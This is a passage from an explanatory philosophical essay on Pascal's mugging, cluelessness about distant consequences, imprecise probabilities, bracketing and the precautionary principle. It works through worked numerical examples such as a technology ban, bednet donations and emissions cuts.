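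If the omitted consequences are larger, the conclusion reverses, but the critic's argument is then Pascal-style too. At 2 in a million, the ban has an expected loss of 11,000 lives, 10,000 of them from the remote catastrophes. The critic can oppose the ban on these grounds only if they accept such arguments. Otherwise, they can use the figure to show that the supporters' own reasoning counts against the ban, but not as a reason of their own for opposing it.

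A forum post, *Pascal’s mugging and Bayes*, claims that the omitted consequences of a mugging are larger than those the analysis includes. If it is possible to produce vast numbers of happy minds, money can probably do more towards that if it is spent elsewhere than if it is given to a mugger. This is a plausible reason not to pay. But anyone who follows it consistently should then spend the five dollars on whatever has the best chance of producing those minds, perhaps physics research, instead of on lunch. A tiny chance of a vast payoff would still decide how they spend the money, even though the mugger would not get it.

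If nobody has examined the omitted consequences, 9,000 lives is only a partial total. Including them could lower or raise it, since the ban might also have remote benefits that nobody has listed. This version of the objection is the easiest to establish. It requires the ban's supporters to extend their analysis, but it doesn't show that the ban is a mistake.

An early exchange about the mugging shows how people can misunderstand each other on this point. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, a reader named Andrew argued that anyone who admits such enormous numbers must also admit the possibility that they "got the sign wrong". Andrew objected that Yudkowsky had made up all the numbers and then assumed that the total had to favour paying. This objection does not require two huge numbers to cancel exactly.

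Andrew offered a more realistic case, in which a man with a bomb in a school demands five dollars. Nobody can assume in advance that paying him could only help, so the police officers who deal with such people should judge whether it would make him more or less likely to light the fuse.

Yudkowsky answered that a negative total would pose the same problem, because the AI he was worried about would behave absurdly whether the calculation favored paying or refusing. Both seem right. Andrew's objection removes the reason for paying the mugger, but it doesn't explain how an AI could keep such possibilities from controlling its decisions.

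### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan defend the claim that the two sides are equal. In their dialogue, the mugger's Boss and her accomplices have surrounded Pascal, and he is reaching for his wallet when a Mysterious Stranger appears. The Stranger asks everyone to imagine that Pascal refuses and that one of the accomplices then gives him 1,000 quadrillion happy days *because* he refused.

The mugger calls this outlandish. Pascal reminds him that they had agreed not to give a probability of zero to anything possible. The Stranger asks how likely Pascal is to receive a reward of this kind, from anyone, if he keeps his wallet. The mugger complains that there are too many possibilities and can't name a minimum, though he had demanded one from Pascal.

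Hiller and Hasan call a possibility "decision-theoretically salient" once someone has taken it into account in a decision, either individually or as part of a series. The mugger makes remote possibilities salient on one side of the choice while the matching ones on the other side go unnoticed. Hiller and Hasan's remedy, which is the many-gods objection with finite rewards, allows a person to set aside a newly salient possibility on realizing that a symmetrical one they had overlooked cancels it.

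Pascal first tries to justify the match by giving every scenario that breaks the laws of nature the same minimal probability. The Stranger rejects this because some of these scenarios combine several others. If two independent miracles each have a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, the chance of both is far lower.

The Stranger instead pairs each outcome of paying with an outcome of refusing. If Pascal hands over his wallet, it might grow wings in the mugger's house and fly into the sink. If he keeps it, it might grow wings at home and fly into his own sink. Each choice makes one of these events more likely, but as far as anyone can tell, the two events are equally likely overall. The Stranger admits that some of the paired outcomes may objectively be more likely than others. He claims only that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one set of outcomes than from the other.

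The same pairing is meant to answer the Boss's scheme, which produced an infinite series of possible rewards. The Stranger replies that Pascal can match it, item by item, with a series of rewards for refusing. Hiller and Hasan conclude that classical decision theory handles all these cases correctly. That holds for a single promise of 1,000 quadrillion days, but it is doubtful for the Boss's scheme. If both series have infinite totals, paying and refusing both have infinite expected value, and subtracting one infinity from another gives no definite answer. Comparing the series item by item does give an answer, but that rule would have to be added to the standard theory.

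### Driving to work

The mugger accuses Pascal of rounding small probabilities down to zero, which Hiller and Hasan agree is irrational. Pascal denies it and gives the example of driving. His car emits greenhouse gases, which have a slight chance of making the world worse and a smaller chance of making it better. He therefore counts the harm, avoids frivolous trips, and drives to work only because he thinks the benefits outweigh it.

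The driving example shows that an action can be harmful on balance even when it has a possible consequence in the opposite direction. In the notation used for the ban, q is well below p.

The mugger then tries to show that Pascal's rule would lead Pascal to ignore ordinary dangers. The mugger might be about to knock him out. The blow might land 10 seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, or 10 seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on. Each of these possibilities is very unlikely, perhaps less likely than the magical reward. If Pascal may ignore the reward, it seems that he may also ignore each of these possibilities, and therefore the whole danger.

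Pascal takes several steps back, because moving away makes a blow less likely overall. The mugger objects that Pascal is adding up possibilities he should assess one at a time. The Stranger's better answer is that moving away also makes a blow less likely at any *particular* moment. Standing still has no hidden advantage to offset this at any moment, so Pascal can't set any of the possible blows aside.

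One strength of the many-muggers reply is that comparing the two options gives the same answer however finely someone divides the danger, since many small differences in the same direction add up to a large one. Anyone who instead ignores probabilities below a fixed threshold can make a danger disappear by dividing it into parts that each fall below the threshold.

### Is the mugger's word evidence?

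The objection therefore depends on whether an opposite consequence offsets the promised reward. Tom McCabe, another commenter on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, suggested an informal test. If our world is a simulation with strange enough programming, typing the letters QWERTYUIOP might cause a nearly infinite amount of suffering outside it. McCabe types them anyway, because he has no more reason to think that typing them would cause suffering than that it would prevent it.

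The test is to take a far-fetched consequence, reverse it, and ask whether anything one knows makes the original more likely than the reverse. In the QWERTYUIOP example, nothing obvious does. Yudkowsky was not satisfied even with this example, because killing people and saving them are different scenarios, and an AI that calculated the two probabilities might not find them exactly equal. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even a tiny difference would determine the AI's decision.

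McCabe thought the mugger's threat was no different from the letters, and saw no reason why withholding five dollars should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Another commenter replied that the mugger had said it would, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

The mugger in Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* makes the same modest claim. He admits that "Trust me!" is not conclusive but thinks it should count at least a little in his favour. Pascal replies that the man's conduct has not inspired confidence in his honesty. That is a reason to give his word very little weight, but the many-muggers reply works only if refusing is as likely to be rewarded as paying, even after the mugger has promised a reward only for paying.

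A little evidence that paying is more likely to be rewarded than refusing would be enough to justify paying. In Bostrom's story the promise is worth 100 expected days and the wallet is worth one. If Pascal thinks an equal reward for refusing is 98 per cent as likely, paying gains 100 − 98 − 1 = 1 day, so he should hand over the wallet. For the two rewards to cancel closely enough to justify refusing, their probabilities must match to within 1 per cent. If the mugger promised a thousand times as much and Pascal's probabilities stayed the same, they would have to match to within a thousandth of 1 per cent.

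One commenter argued that the mugger's word is no evidence of what he will do, because either he comes from outside the simulation, in which case what we know about human honesty may not apply to him, or he is telling an outrageous lie for money. But if he is lying about his powers, no lives are at stake, so Pascal only needs to consider the case in which the powers are real. A being with such powers would be hard to predict, and its threat might even be a test that Pascal passes by refusing. Still, being unable to predict someone is not a reason to think they are exactly as likely to do the opposite of what they say. Another commenter observed that there is no obvious motive for hurting people only if the victim *does* pay.

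So the mugger's promise differs from the string of letters. If his word were the only evidence, it would probably favour paying, and the many-muggers reply would fail.

### Why would he want a wallet?

Hiller and Hasan reply that the mugger's behaviour is evidence against him. A Boss with nearly unlimited powers, the Stranger remarks, would hardly need to bother with Pascal's wallet. They support this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence. Let S be the hypothesis that the mugger has superpowers and M the fact that he is trying to mug Pascal. Then

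P(S given M) = P(M given S) × P(S) / [P(M given S) × P(S) + P(M given not-S) × P(not-S)].

Whether the attempted mugging (M) makes it more or less likely that the mugger has superpowers (S) depends on how P(M given S) compares with P(M given not-S). People without superpowers sometimes rob strangers in alleys, but someone who could create quadrillions of happy days would have much less reason to. Suppose Pascal starts by giving any passer-by a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of having superpowers, and thinks that people who have them are a thousand times less likely than others to attempt a mugging like this one. After the attempt, the chance falls to about one in a quintillion.

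Bostrom's mugger does explain why he wants the money. He calls the deal foreign trade and says that Pascal's currency is worth a lot in the Seventh Dimension, where it will help a great many orphans. If this were true, a visitor with magic powers might well ask for Pascal's wallet. But Pascal would have to believe both that the mugger has magic powers and that the money is worth so much there, and a thief would have good reason to invent both claims.

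The Bayesian answer is convincing about the mugger's powers, but it is less clear how much it helps with Pascal's decision. Cutting the probability to a thousandth of its previous value reduces the expected gain from 100 days to a tenth of a day, so Pascal should refuse. But the mugger can then promise a thousand times as much, which brings the expected gain back to 100 days unless the larger promise also makes him less credible.

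The answer is more effective when Pascal compares the two sides. An attempted mugging makes it less likely that this man is a generous magician, but it doesn't seem to make it less likely that some other being rewards people who keep their wallets. The mugger's promise strengthens the case for paying, though the fact that he wants so little money weakens it. Hiller and Hasan think the second effect is larger, and they are probably right, but nobody has measured either one. If it is larger, the two sides are not equal, and the remote possibilities favour keeping the wallet. Pascal would then be refusing because of a minute chance of bliss, which is not the common-sense reason for refusing.

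Hiller and Hasan also say that people are just as likely to get the bliss by going about their ordinary business. This is true if the bliss would arrive whether or not Pascal pays, but then it makes no difference to his choice. Only a reward that depends on his not paying could cancel one that depends on his paying. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined a game in which choosing 1 wins a lottery ticket and choosing 0 wins nothing. People at other tables are winning tickets too, but that is no reason to choose 0. Similarly, suppose there is already a one-in-ten chance that some unrelated disaster will kill 10 billion people. A ban that lowers the total risk by one in a million still saves 10,000 lives in expectation.

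This affects Pascal's reasoning about the St Petersburg game at the end of the dialogue. If he threw fifty heads in a row (about a one-in-a-quadrillion chance), he would be more inclined to suspect madness or a faulty simulation than to expect his winnings. He wonders whether, beyond some point, the way the coins fall makes no difference to his chance of the reward. His suspicions are a good reason to doubt that the game would pay out. But as long as playing adds something to his chance of the reward, rewards that don't depend on the coins can't cancel that increase.

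### When people are working towards a goal

It is harder to find an equally likely opposite consequence for deliberate work than for a stranger's promise. Astronomers who track asteroids are more likely to help prevent an impact than to cause one. A surgeon could save a child who grows up to deflect an asteroid, but preventing an impact that way requires a much longer series of coincidences than paying astronomers does. People usually choose a method because they can see how it leads to their goal, which makes the method more likely to advance the goal than to set it back.

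Hiller and Hasan accept a limit of this kind when they discuss Balfour. They write in a note that their reply works against his argument only to the extent that the tiny risks to future people have symmetrical counterparts. They believe at least some of these risks do, but they don't give reasons.

The objection probably applies to the plague in Balfour's pub. For all Pascal knows, the secret organisation could equally be making the plague at the brewery, in which case his £2 would help keep its laboratory running. He has only the stranger's word to favour one version over the other. The risk of nuclear war is different because diplomats and historians know a good deal about how wars start, and some of that knowledge favours particular precautions.

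Good intentions don't guarantee a favourable balance, however. Opponents in a dispute often have a goal of their own. Suppose a government is deciding whether to ban research on dangerous viruses. Supporters of the ban want to stop a virus escaping from a laboratory, while the researchers want to have a vaccine ready before a similar virus emerges in nature. Both groups are trying to prevent a pandemic, and each can describe how the other might cause one. The general point that work tends to advance its goal supports both groups, so it doesn't settle whether the ban is wise. The philosopher Neil Manson has raised this kind of difficulty for precautionary policies in general.

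The remaining task is to estimate how likely each outcome is, using evidence about laboratories, viruses and vaccines. Rough estimates can be enough. In the original example, where the ban had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing 10 billion deaths, a ban twice as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one still saves an expected net 4,000 lives. If its designers understand the technology so poorly that the odds are only 20 to 19 in their favour, the ban causes an expected net loss of 500 lives.

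## When opposite possibilities cancel out

Two opposite catastrophes cancel out if they are equally bad and equally likely. But when the stakes are vast and finite, roughly equal probabilities aren't enough, which is why McCabe's QWERTYUIOP example didn't satisfy Yudkowsky. In *Pascal's Mugging* he accepted that the many-gods objection easily answers the original wager, because infinities are "featureless and blank" and one is as large as another. Finite stakes have a definite size, so any difference between the two probabilities still matters.

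The ban on a new technology shows how this small-imbalance argument works. With 10 billion lives at stake, a 1-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.95-in-a-million chance of causing one were close enough for the 1,000 certain deaths to count against the ban. Now suppose that the catastrophe would also rule out all future generations, so that 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, as in Balfour's pub. The difference of 0.05 in a million is then worth

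(0.05 / 1,000,000) × 10¹⁶ = 500 million lives,

and the 1,000 certain deaths hardly matter. If the chance of causing a catastrophe were 1.05 in a million instead, the ban would lose 500 million lives.

The certain deaths would decide the matter only if the two probabilities matched to within one part in 10 million. Nobody can estimate the effects of a ban that precisely, so anyone who says that the two sides cancel needs an argument that the probabilities are exactly equal, and that argument can't come from measurement.

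### The principle of indifference

The usual argument that opposite possibilities cancel out relies on symmetry. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* (2016) that two propositions are *evidentially symmetric* for a person who has no more reason to believe one than the other. Under the *principle of indifference*, this person should give them equal probabilities. Someone who knows only that a coin is about to be tossed should give heads a probability of ½, because any other number would be arbitrary.

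Suppose a choice between acts A and B might lead to either of two distant outcomes, with values V₁ and V₂. Let r be the probability that A would lead to the first outcome and B to the second, and s the probability that it would be the other way round. Together these possibilities add

(r − s) × (V₁ − V₂)

to the expected advantage of A. If r and s are exactly equal, this is zero, however far apart the two values are. A real symmetry would therefore answer the small-imbalance argument.

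A well-known flaw of the principle is that it can give the same event different probabilities, depending on how the possibilities are divided. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf where each book has a cover of a single colour. The book will be either red or not red, which suggests a probability of ½ for red. But it will also be red, blue, green or some other colour, which suggests a much lower probability. Many philosophers have abandoned the principle for this reason.

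Greaves thinks they go too far. The book shows only that the principle doesn't hold for every way of dividing up the possibilities. Statisticians who analyse medical trials often start from a "flat" prior, which treats the possible results alike, and someone who refused all such assumptions would have no reason to trust a doctor about which treatments work. She admits that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle applies.

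Sometimes there is positive evidence that opposite possibilities are symmetrical. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, repeats an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which someone draws a coin from an urn. For every coin biased towards its black side, the urn contains another equally biased towards its grey side. The person doesn't know which way the drawn coin is biased, but the pairing is an excellent reason to give each side a probability of exactly ½. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that the possible gods, or the possible effects of a ban, come in matching pairs.

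### Lenman's argument

Philosophers debating ethics had already asked whether unforeseen consequences cancel out. In 2000 James Lenman argued against consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends entirely on its consequences. He reasoned that most of those consequences lie far in the future, where nobody can predict them, so consequentialists should admit to *cluelessness*, meaning that they cannot say which of two acts has the better consequences overall.

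Mogensen illustrates the problem with a story about Johann Kühberger, a musician at the cathedral in Passau. Kühberger told a colleague that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If so, a good deed made the horrors of the Nazi state possible. But so did every earlier act that Kühberger's existence depended on, including whatever brought his parents together.

Even trivial acts have such effects. Greaves imagines pausing on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, and they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child goes on to do is then partly a result of helping the old lady.

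A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) uses the argument against consequentialism. Hitler's decision to start the Holocaust also changed who was born afterwards, on an enormous scale, so a consequentialist would seem unable to tell whether it was wrong. Since it plainly was wrong, on this argument consequentialism must be false.

Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to show that the good and bad effects don't even out over the centuries. If a gambler bets a dollar on heads in each of 10,000 tosses, the wins and losses mostly offset each other, but on average the gambler still ends up about $80 ahead or behind. After a million tosses the average is about $800, because it grows with the square root of the number of tosses. Similarly, the lives that the pause at the roadside changes will almost certainly make far more difference, for better or worse, than the help did.

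But before the tosses the gambler's *expected* winnings are zero, and he has no reason to prefer heads to tails. Greaves defends the old lady's helper in the same way. Helping her might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is just as plausible that the dictator would arise because nobody helped her. In expectation the two possibilities cancel, leaving the benefit of getting her safely across.

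Lenman objects that this defence relies on the principle of indifference, which he rejects. A forum post, *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, answers that the defence needs no such principle, because saving a child has an expected value of one life and our ignorance of the future gives us no reason to do otherwise.

The defence does need some version of the principle of indifference, but only for stories that match in every detail, where the principle is very hard to deny. Suppose somebody has a groundless hunch that the dictator is slightly more likely if they help. The expected harm would then outweigh the good of helping. The obvious criticism of the hunch is that the evidence calls for equal probabilities, which appeals to that principle.

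### Reasons on both sides

Greaves calls the old lady's case *simple cluelessness*. In *complex cluelessness*, three things are true:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseen consequences of A would tend to be substantially better than those of B.
2. There are some reasons to think the opposite.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bednets. The usual calculation of its benefits counts the young children it saves from dying of malaria. But saving children also affects population size. In some of the studies Mogensen reviews, parents respond to lower child mortality by having fewer children, enough to offset the lives saved. In others, births fall by less. Even if researchers settled this, they would still have to decide whether a larger population is good.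 More people put more strain on the natural world, but they also produce more inventions. Free nets from abroad might also make governments less inclined to provide health care themselves.

The case for thinking the world is overpopulated differs in substance from the case for thinking it is underpopulated, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply, and no plausible principle requires a 50–50 split whenever the arguments on a question are inconclusive.

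Someone who is indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails will choose heads for an extra penny. But someone who can't decide between nursing in Leeds and studying music in Vienna will usually still be undecided if the hospital adds £10 to the salary, which shows that they didn't consider the two careers equally good.

Pascal's mugging doesn't look like simple cluelessness either. The mugger's promise and his odd interest in a wallet are different kinds of evidence, so Hiller and Hasan can't use the principle of indifference in their many-muggers reply to show that the two balance exactly. They need to show that his interest in the wallet counts against paying at least as much as his promise counts in favour.

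*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. Few real decisions involve only simple cluelessness, and Greaves herself finds complex cluelessness in choices about going to war, having children and giving up caffeine. She observes that most people put up with it in everyday life, and that someone paralysed by every such choice would seem almost ill. But matching stories still differ from conflicting evidence, even if most decisions involve both.

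Joanna Burch-Brown is more optimistic. In *Clues for consequentialists* (2014), she uses statistical theory to argue that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people have good reason to follow them. Her argument helps where experience shows how a pattern turns out, but nobody has observed how saving children's lives affects the next thousand years.

### Imprecise probabilities

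If the evidence doesn't support equal probabilities, it may not support any exact probabilities. Mogensen argues that a single number can understate how uncertain people are. He instead represents their beliefs with a set of probability functions, which contains every complete assignment of probabilities that the evidence leaves open. A person might then put the chance of some event at between 30 and 80 per cent without favouring any number in between. With these *imprecise probabilities*, an option has a range of expected values instead of one.

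*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with invented numbers. A donor can give to the Against Malaria Foundation or to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for critically ill children. Saving a child is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. Future generations lose 100 if natural resources run out and gain 50 if they don't.

| | Resources run out | Resources last |
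|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 10 − 100 = −90 | 10 + 50 = 60 |
| Wish | 1 − 100 = −99 | 1 + 50 = 51 |

If the donor pays for a wish, the chance that resources run out is 0.3, so the expected value is (0.3 × −99) + (0.7 × 51) = 6. If the donor pays for bednets, population growth might raise that chance to as much as 0.8, so the expected value is between 15 and −60. The nets' advantage over the wish is therefore between 9 and −66. This range includes zero, so the donor can't say which gift is better. The nets are better only if the chance that resources run out is below 0.36.

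Mogensen combines imprecise probabilities with a rule called maximality, which permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on *every* probability function in the set. In the example, the rule permits both gifts. He thinks it probably does in reality too, although granting a wish costs about $7,500 on average and GiveWell estimated in 2018 that bednets could save a young child's life for about $4,500.

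His reason is that tiny changes in the risk of human extinction dominate the comparison. Bostrom calculated that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bednets presumably change the risk by some minute amount through their effects on population, economic growth and technology, but nobody knows whether they raise or lower it.

Mogensen admits he can't prove that reasonable probabilities are so spread out. He also discusses a case, due to Adam Elga, in which maximality gives poor advice. Suppose someone puts the chance of rain at between 30 and 70 per cent and knows they will be offered two bets, one after the other. The first pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. The second pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Each has an expected value between −$2.50 and $7.50, so maximality allows the person to refuse both.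 Yet accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. Mogensen claims only that nobody can rule out maximality. He is inclined to think the orthodox ranking of charities is right, but he doesn't know how to defend it.

Another response is to insist on precise probabilities anyway. On this view, which Greaves takes seriously, each person settles on a number and calculates expected values from it. But with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, whether to ban a technology would depend on an arbitrary digit far down in somebody's guess. It seems better to admit to a range of probabilities.

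Imprecision also weakens what a critic of the ban can conclude. Suppose the ban has a 1-in-a-million chance of preventing 10 billion deaths, and experts can say only that its chance of causing them is between 0.5 and 2 in a million. Including the 1,000 deaths it is certain to cause, the ban's expected effect ranges from saving 4,000 lives to losing 11,000. Cutting the certain deaths to 900 would shift both figures by 100, but the range would still include both gains and losses. If the catastrophes cancelled exactly, the certain deaths would be a decisive reason to reject the ban. With this range, maximality permits the government to reject or adopt it. Likewise, if Pascal is clueless about the mugger's offer, he may either keep his wallet or hand it over.

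### Bracketing

Kollin and colleagues want a firmer answer. They propose *bracketing*, which means setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and deciding on the rest. In the donation example, the donor can't tell which gift is better for future generations. With those effects set aside, saving a child beats granting a wish by 10 to 1, so the donor should pay for the nets.

Bracketing gives the same verdict on the ban, with its range of 0.5 to 2 in a million, as exact cancellation would have. The ban is clearly worse for the 1,000 people it is certain to kill, and nobody can say whether it is better or worse for everyone else. The government should therefore reject it, without having to claim that the two catastrophes are equally likely.

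Bracketing has two versions. *Bottom-up* bracketing considers each affected person separately and leaves out anyone for whom the better option is unclear. This can go badly wrong, as in the choice below, which affects Ann, Bob and Cat. The event in the table could have any probability from 0 to 1.

| | The event happens | It doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 1, Bob 10, Cat 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0, Cat 10 |
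| Option B | Ann 0, Bob 0, Cat 20 | Ann 0, Bob 20, Cat 0 |

Option B produces a total of 20 whatever happens, and option A only 11. But nobody can say which option is better for Bob, or which is better for Cat. Bottom-up bracketing therefore ignores Bob and Cat and recommends option A because it is better for Ann.

*Top-down* bracketing instead uses the largest groups for which one option is clearly better or the two are clearly equal. Here the largest such group contains all three people, so the method selects option B. Kollin and colleagues prefer this version.

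Both versions of bracketing can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, because each comparison may set aside different people. Someone who follows such a ranking one step at a time can end up swapping an option for a slightly worse copy of it. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having people rule out any plan that is clearly worse when everyone counts, then compare the remaining plans as wholes. This approach sometimes requires people to act against bracketing's own ranking of two outcomes.

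The philosopher Hedden objects to a similar principle, arguing that when neither of two options is better for a person, the reasons on each side needn't balance exactly, so a further reason from elsewhere needn't decide the choice. Kollin and colleagues reply that this begs the question, since they propose that such a person provides no reason either way. They defend the proposal mainly by arguing that it fits common sense about cases like the nets.

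The ban reveals another problem with bracketing. Suppose 10¹⁶ lives are at stake and experts put the chance that the ban causes a catastrophe at between 0.5 and 0.99 in a million. Even at the top of that range, the ban saves about 100 million lives in expectation, so the government must adopt it. If the experts raise the upper figure to 1.01, nobody can say whether the ban is good for people in general. Bracketing then drops those people from the calculation, and the government must reject the ban because of the 1,000 certain deaths. Bracketing was supposed to stop tiny differences in probability from deciding everything, but the decision here still depends on a tiny difference at the edge of the range, and the edges of such ranges are also guesses.

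Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours helping people now over trying to shape the distant future. This conclusion follows only if people are clueless about the distant future.

### Television and aliens

Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, suggests how to tell when opposite possibilities don't cancel out. He says nearly anything people do could in principle prove catastrophic, but there is usually no reason to think acting is riskier than abstaining. Climate change is different because it has "a well-theorized causal mechanism", and both theory and evidence indicate that higher concentrations of greenhouse gases are more dangerous than lower ones. Rendall puts nuclear war in the same category and thinks that, for now, few other threats belong there.

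A causal mechanism can put every reasonable estimate of a policy's net effect on the same side of zero. Suppose experts agreed that the ban's chance of preventing 10 billion deaths exceeded its chance of causing them by between 0.2 and 0.8 in a million. The ban would then save an expected 1,000 to 7,000 lives on balance, and the government could adopt it without knowing the exact figure.

Rendall tests his position on an example adapted from the philosopher Jon Elster. Television broadcasts might attract visitors from outer space, who might destroy the Earth or save it from some other threat. These two probabilities are unlikely to be exactly equal. Suppose our very tentative best guess is that destruction is slightly more likely. Should that guess decide whether to broadcast *The Simpsons*?

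Rendall finds the question absurd at first sight but doesn't dismiss it. He thinks it was reasonable for the physicist Arthur Compton to consider whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, even if the chance was only about three in a million. Perhaps television seems safe only because people are used to it. He also holds that when reliable information is lacking, it is rational to use whatever information there is, even "a vague hunch".

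That advice undermines his criterion. If a hunch leads someone to judge destruction more likely than rescue by one in a trillion, and 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, the expected net loss from broadcasting is 10,000 lives. A hunch about any activity could have the same effect, so the list of threats would no longer be short.

The criterion gives a better answer if the mechanism has to explain why one outcome is more likely than its opposite. Radio signals could attract aliens' attention because they travel into space, where someone could detect them, but no comparable mechanism indicates whether the visitors would save the Earth or destroy it. They could destroy it at any time and could save it only if something else was threatening it. But a civilization that lasted long enough to cross space might have had to become peaceful. The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was different,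 because physicists could study the reaction that might have ignited it, and no matching process would have made the bomb save the world.

So Rendall is right that the two possibilities don't cancel exactly. This is a case of complex cluelessness, with weak reasons on both sides that nobody knows how to weigh against each other. Maximality would permit the broadcast. Under bracketing, the decision would depend only on television's ordinary pros and cons.

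The choice is harder when both sides have a plausible mechanism, as in the dispute over research on dangerous viruses. Kollin and colleagues, following Friederich, give the example of reducing nuclear arsenals, which could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. That danger is much better grounded than the danger of hostile aliens, but so is the benefit it would have to outweigh. Because each side has its own mechanism, we can't treat the choice as symmetrical, but this doesn't show which mechanism is stronger.

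## Precaution when the remedy might also be catastrophic

Governments often have to decide how to handle dangers that nobody can estimate confidently. Since the 1980s many laws and treaties have relied on the *precautionary principle*, the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. Under the weak form in the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Strong forms require action. In 1998 scientists, lawyers and environmentalists meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, agreed that any activity threatening health or the environment calls for precautions, even if nobody has fully established how it would cause harm.

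A strong precautionary principle, like Pascal's wager, can let the mere possibility of disaster settle a decision. It faces the same objection, because the precaution might also lead to disaster.

### The catastrophe principle

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that every precautionary principle has three parts, which Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, describe:

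- The *damage condition* specifies the kind of harm an activity might do.
- The *knowledge condition* specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm.
- The *remedy* specifies what to do about it, from paying for research into alternatives to banning the activity.

Precautionary principles differ in the damage they cover, the knowledge they require, and the remedy they prescribe. The Wingspread statement covers any harm to health or the environment, does not require complete knowledge of causes, and prescribes unspecified "precautionary measures". Manson criticizes a version he calls the *catastrophe principle*. Its damage condition is a catastrophe, and its knowledge condition is only that, for all anyone knows, the activity might lead to one. If both conditions hold, the remedy is compulsory, however unlikely the catastrophe is.

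Manson's refutation turns the principle on its own remedy. Rendall repeats his example, which goes like this:

1. For all anyone knows, high greenhouse gas emissions could lead to catastrophe. The principle therefore requires governments to cut them.
2. For all anyone knows, cutting emissions could cause a worldwide depression. The depression could bring militarist regimes to power, and they could start a thermonuclear war.
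3. Cutting emissions might therefore be catastrophic as well, so the principle requires governments not to do it.
4. Governments can't both cut emissions and not cut them.

This is the many-gods objection applied to public policy. The problem extends beyond climate change, because anyone with a little imagination can connect almost any precaution to a disaster.

The argument succeeds against the catastrophe principle, but it is not an argument against cutting emissions. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three steps from emissions cuts to nuclear war has a one-in-a-hundred chance of following from the one before, so that the whole sequence has a one-in-a-million chance. If high emissions have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe, they are a thousand times as dangerous as the cuts. Comparing the two probabilities therefore gives a good reason to cut emissions.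 The catastrophe principle rules out this comparison because its knowledge condition treats all possibilities alike. Rendall, who regards climate change as one of the few dangers with a well-understood mechanism, draws a similar conclusion.

Elster begins *Pascal and decision theory* (2003) with a harder case, in which both burning fossil fuel and drastically cutting its use might cause human extinction. Suppose a plausible model of the atmosphere predicts that humanity will die out unless it burns far less fossil fuel. No finite benefit of fossil fuel seems able to outweigh a real possibility of extinction, so drastic cuts seem justified. But suppose a plausible economic model also predicts that drastic cuts would lead to economic collapse, then nuclear war, and then a nuclear winter that kills everyone.

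Someone can dismiss Manson's story about militarist regimes by demanding evidence, because the story only had to be possible. The same demand doesn't rule out either of the competing dangers in Elster's example, because each has a plausible model behind it.

In 2005 the philosopher Steve Clarke extended Manson's and Sunstein's criticisms to new technologies. People who wanted to halt or restrict research on artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetic engineering because of possible catastrophes usually appealed to the precautionary principle. Clarke argued that any version of the principle strong enough to support significant restrictions leads to contradictory recommendations, though weaker versions do not.

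The first half of this dilemma is convincing if the strong versions ignore probabilities, but the second half is doubtful. A principle that required governments to compare the danger of a technology with the danger of banning it would not contradict itself, and it could still support a ban that was twice as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one.

### Why people see only some of the risks

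In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a precautionary principle can contradict itself even when no catastrophe is involved. He considers a strong version that demands regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the cost of regulating is high. The evidence for the risk may be speculative, as long as it meets a minimal standard of scientific plausibility. Sunstein argues that this version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing.

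Regulation can create risks. Long trials protect patients from dangerous drugs, but they keep effective drugs from people who need them. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal. The cost of regulation can also harm people's health by making them poorer, since poorer people tend to be less healthy.

Sunstein's figures for arsenic in American drinking water show how this last effect might work. In the worst case, the existing limit of 50 parts per billion would allow more than 100 deaths a year. A proposed limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death range from $7 million to $50 million. At those rates, spending $200 million a year would cause between 4 and 29 deaths a year. The stricter limit might also raise the price of tap water, and some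 households might switch to private wells that contain more arsenic.

Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these estimates, and he acknowledges that researchers dispute the link between spending and deaths. He argues that the strong principle counts against both limits, because each carries a possible risk to life.

He then asks why so many people nevertheless think the principle gives clear advice. His answer is that they notice only some of the risks, and he suggests five reasons:

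- *Loss aversion*. People mind losing what they have more than they mind missing a gain of the same size, so they notice the harm a new technology might do more readily than the good it might have done.
- *A belief in benevolent nature*. People tend to see danger in human interference and safety in natural processes, though many natural processes are dangerous.
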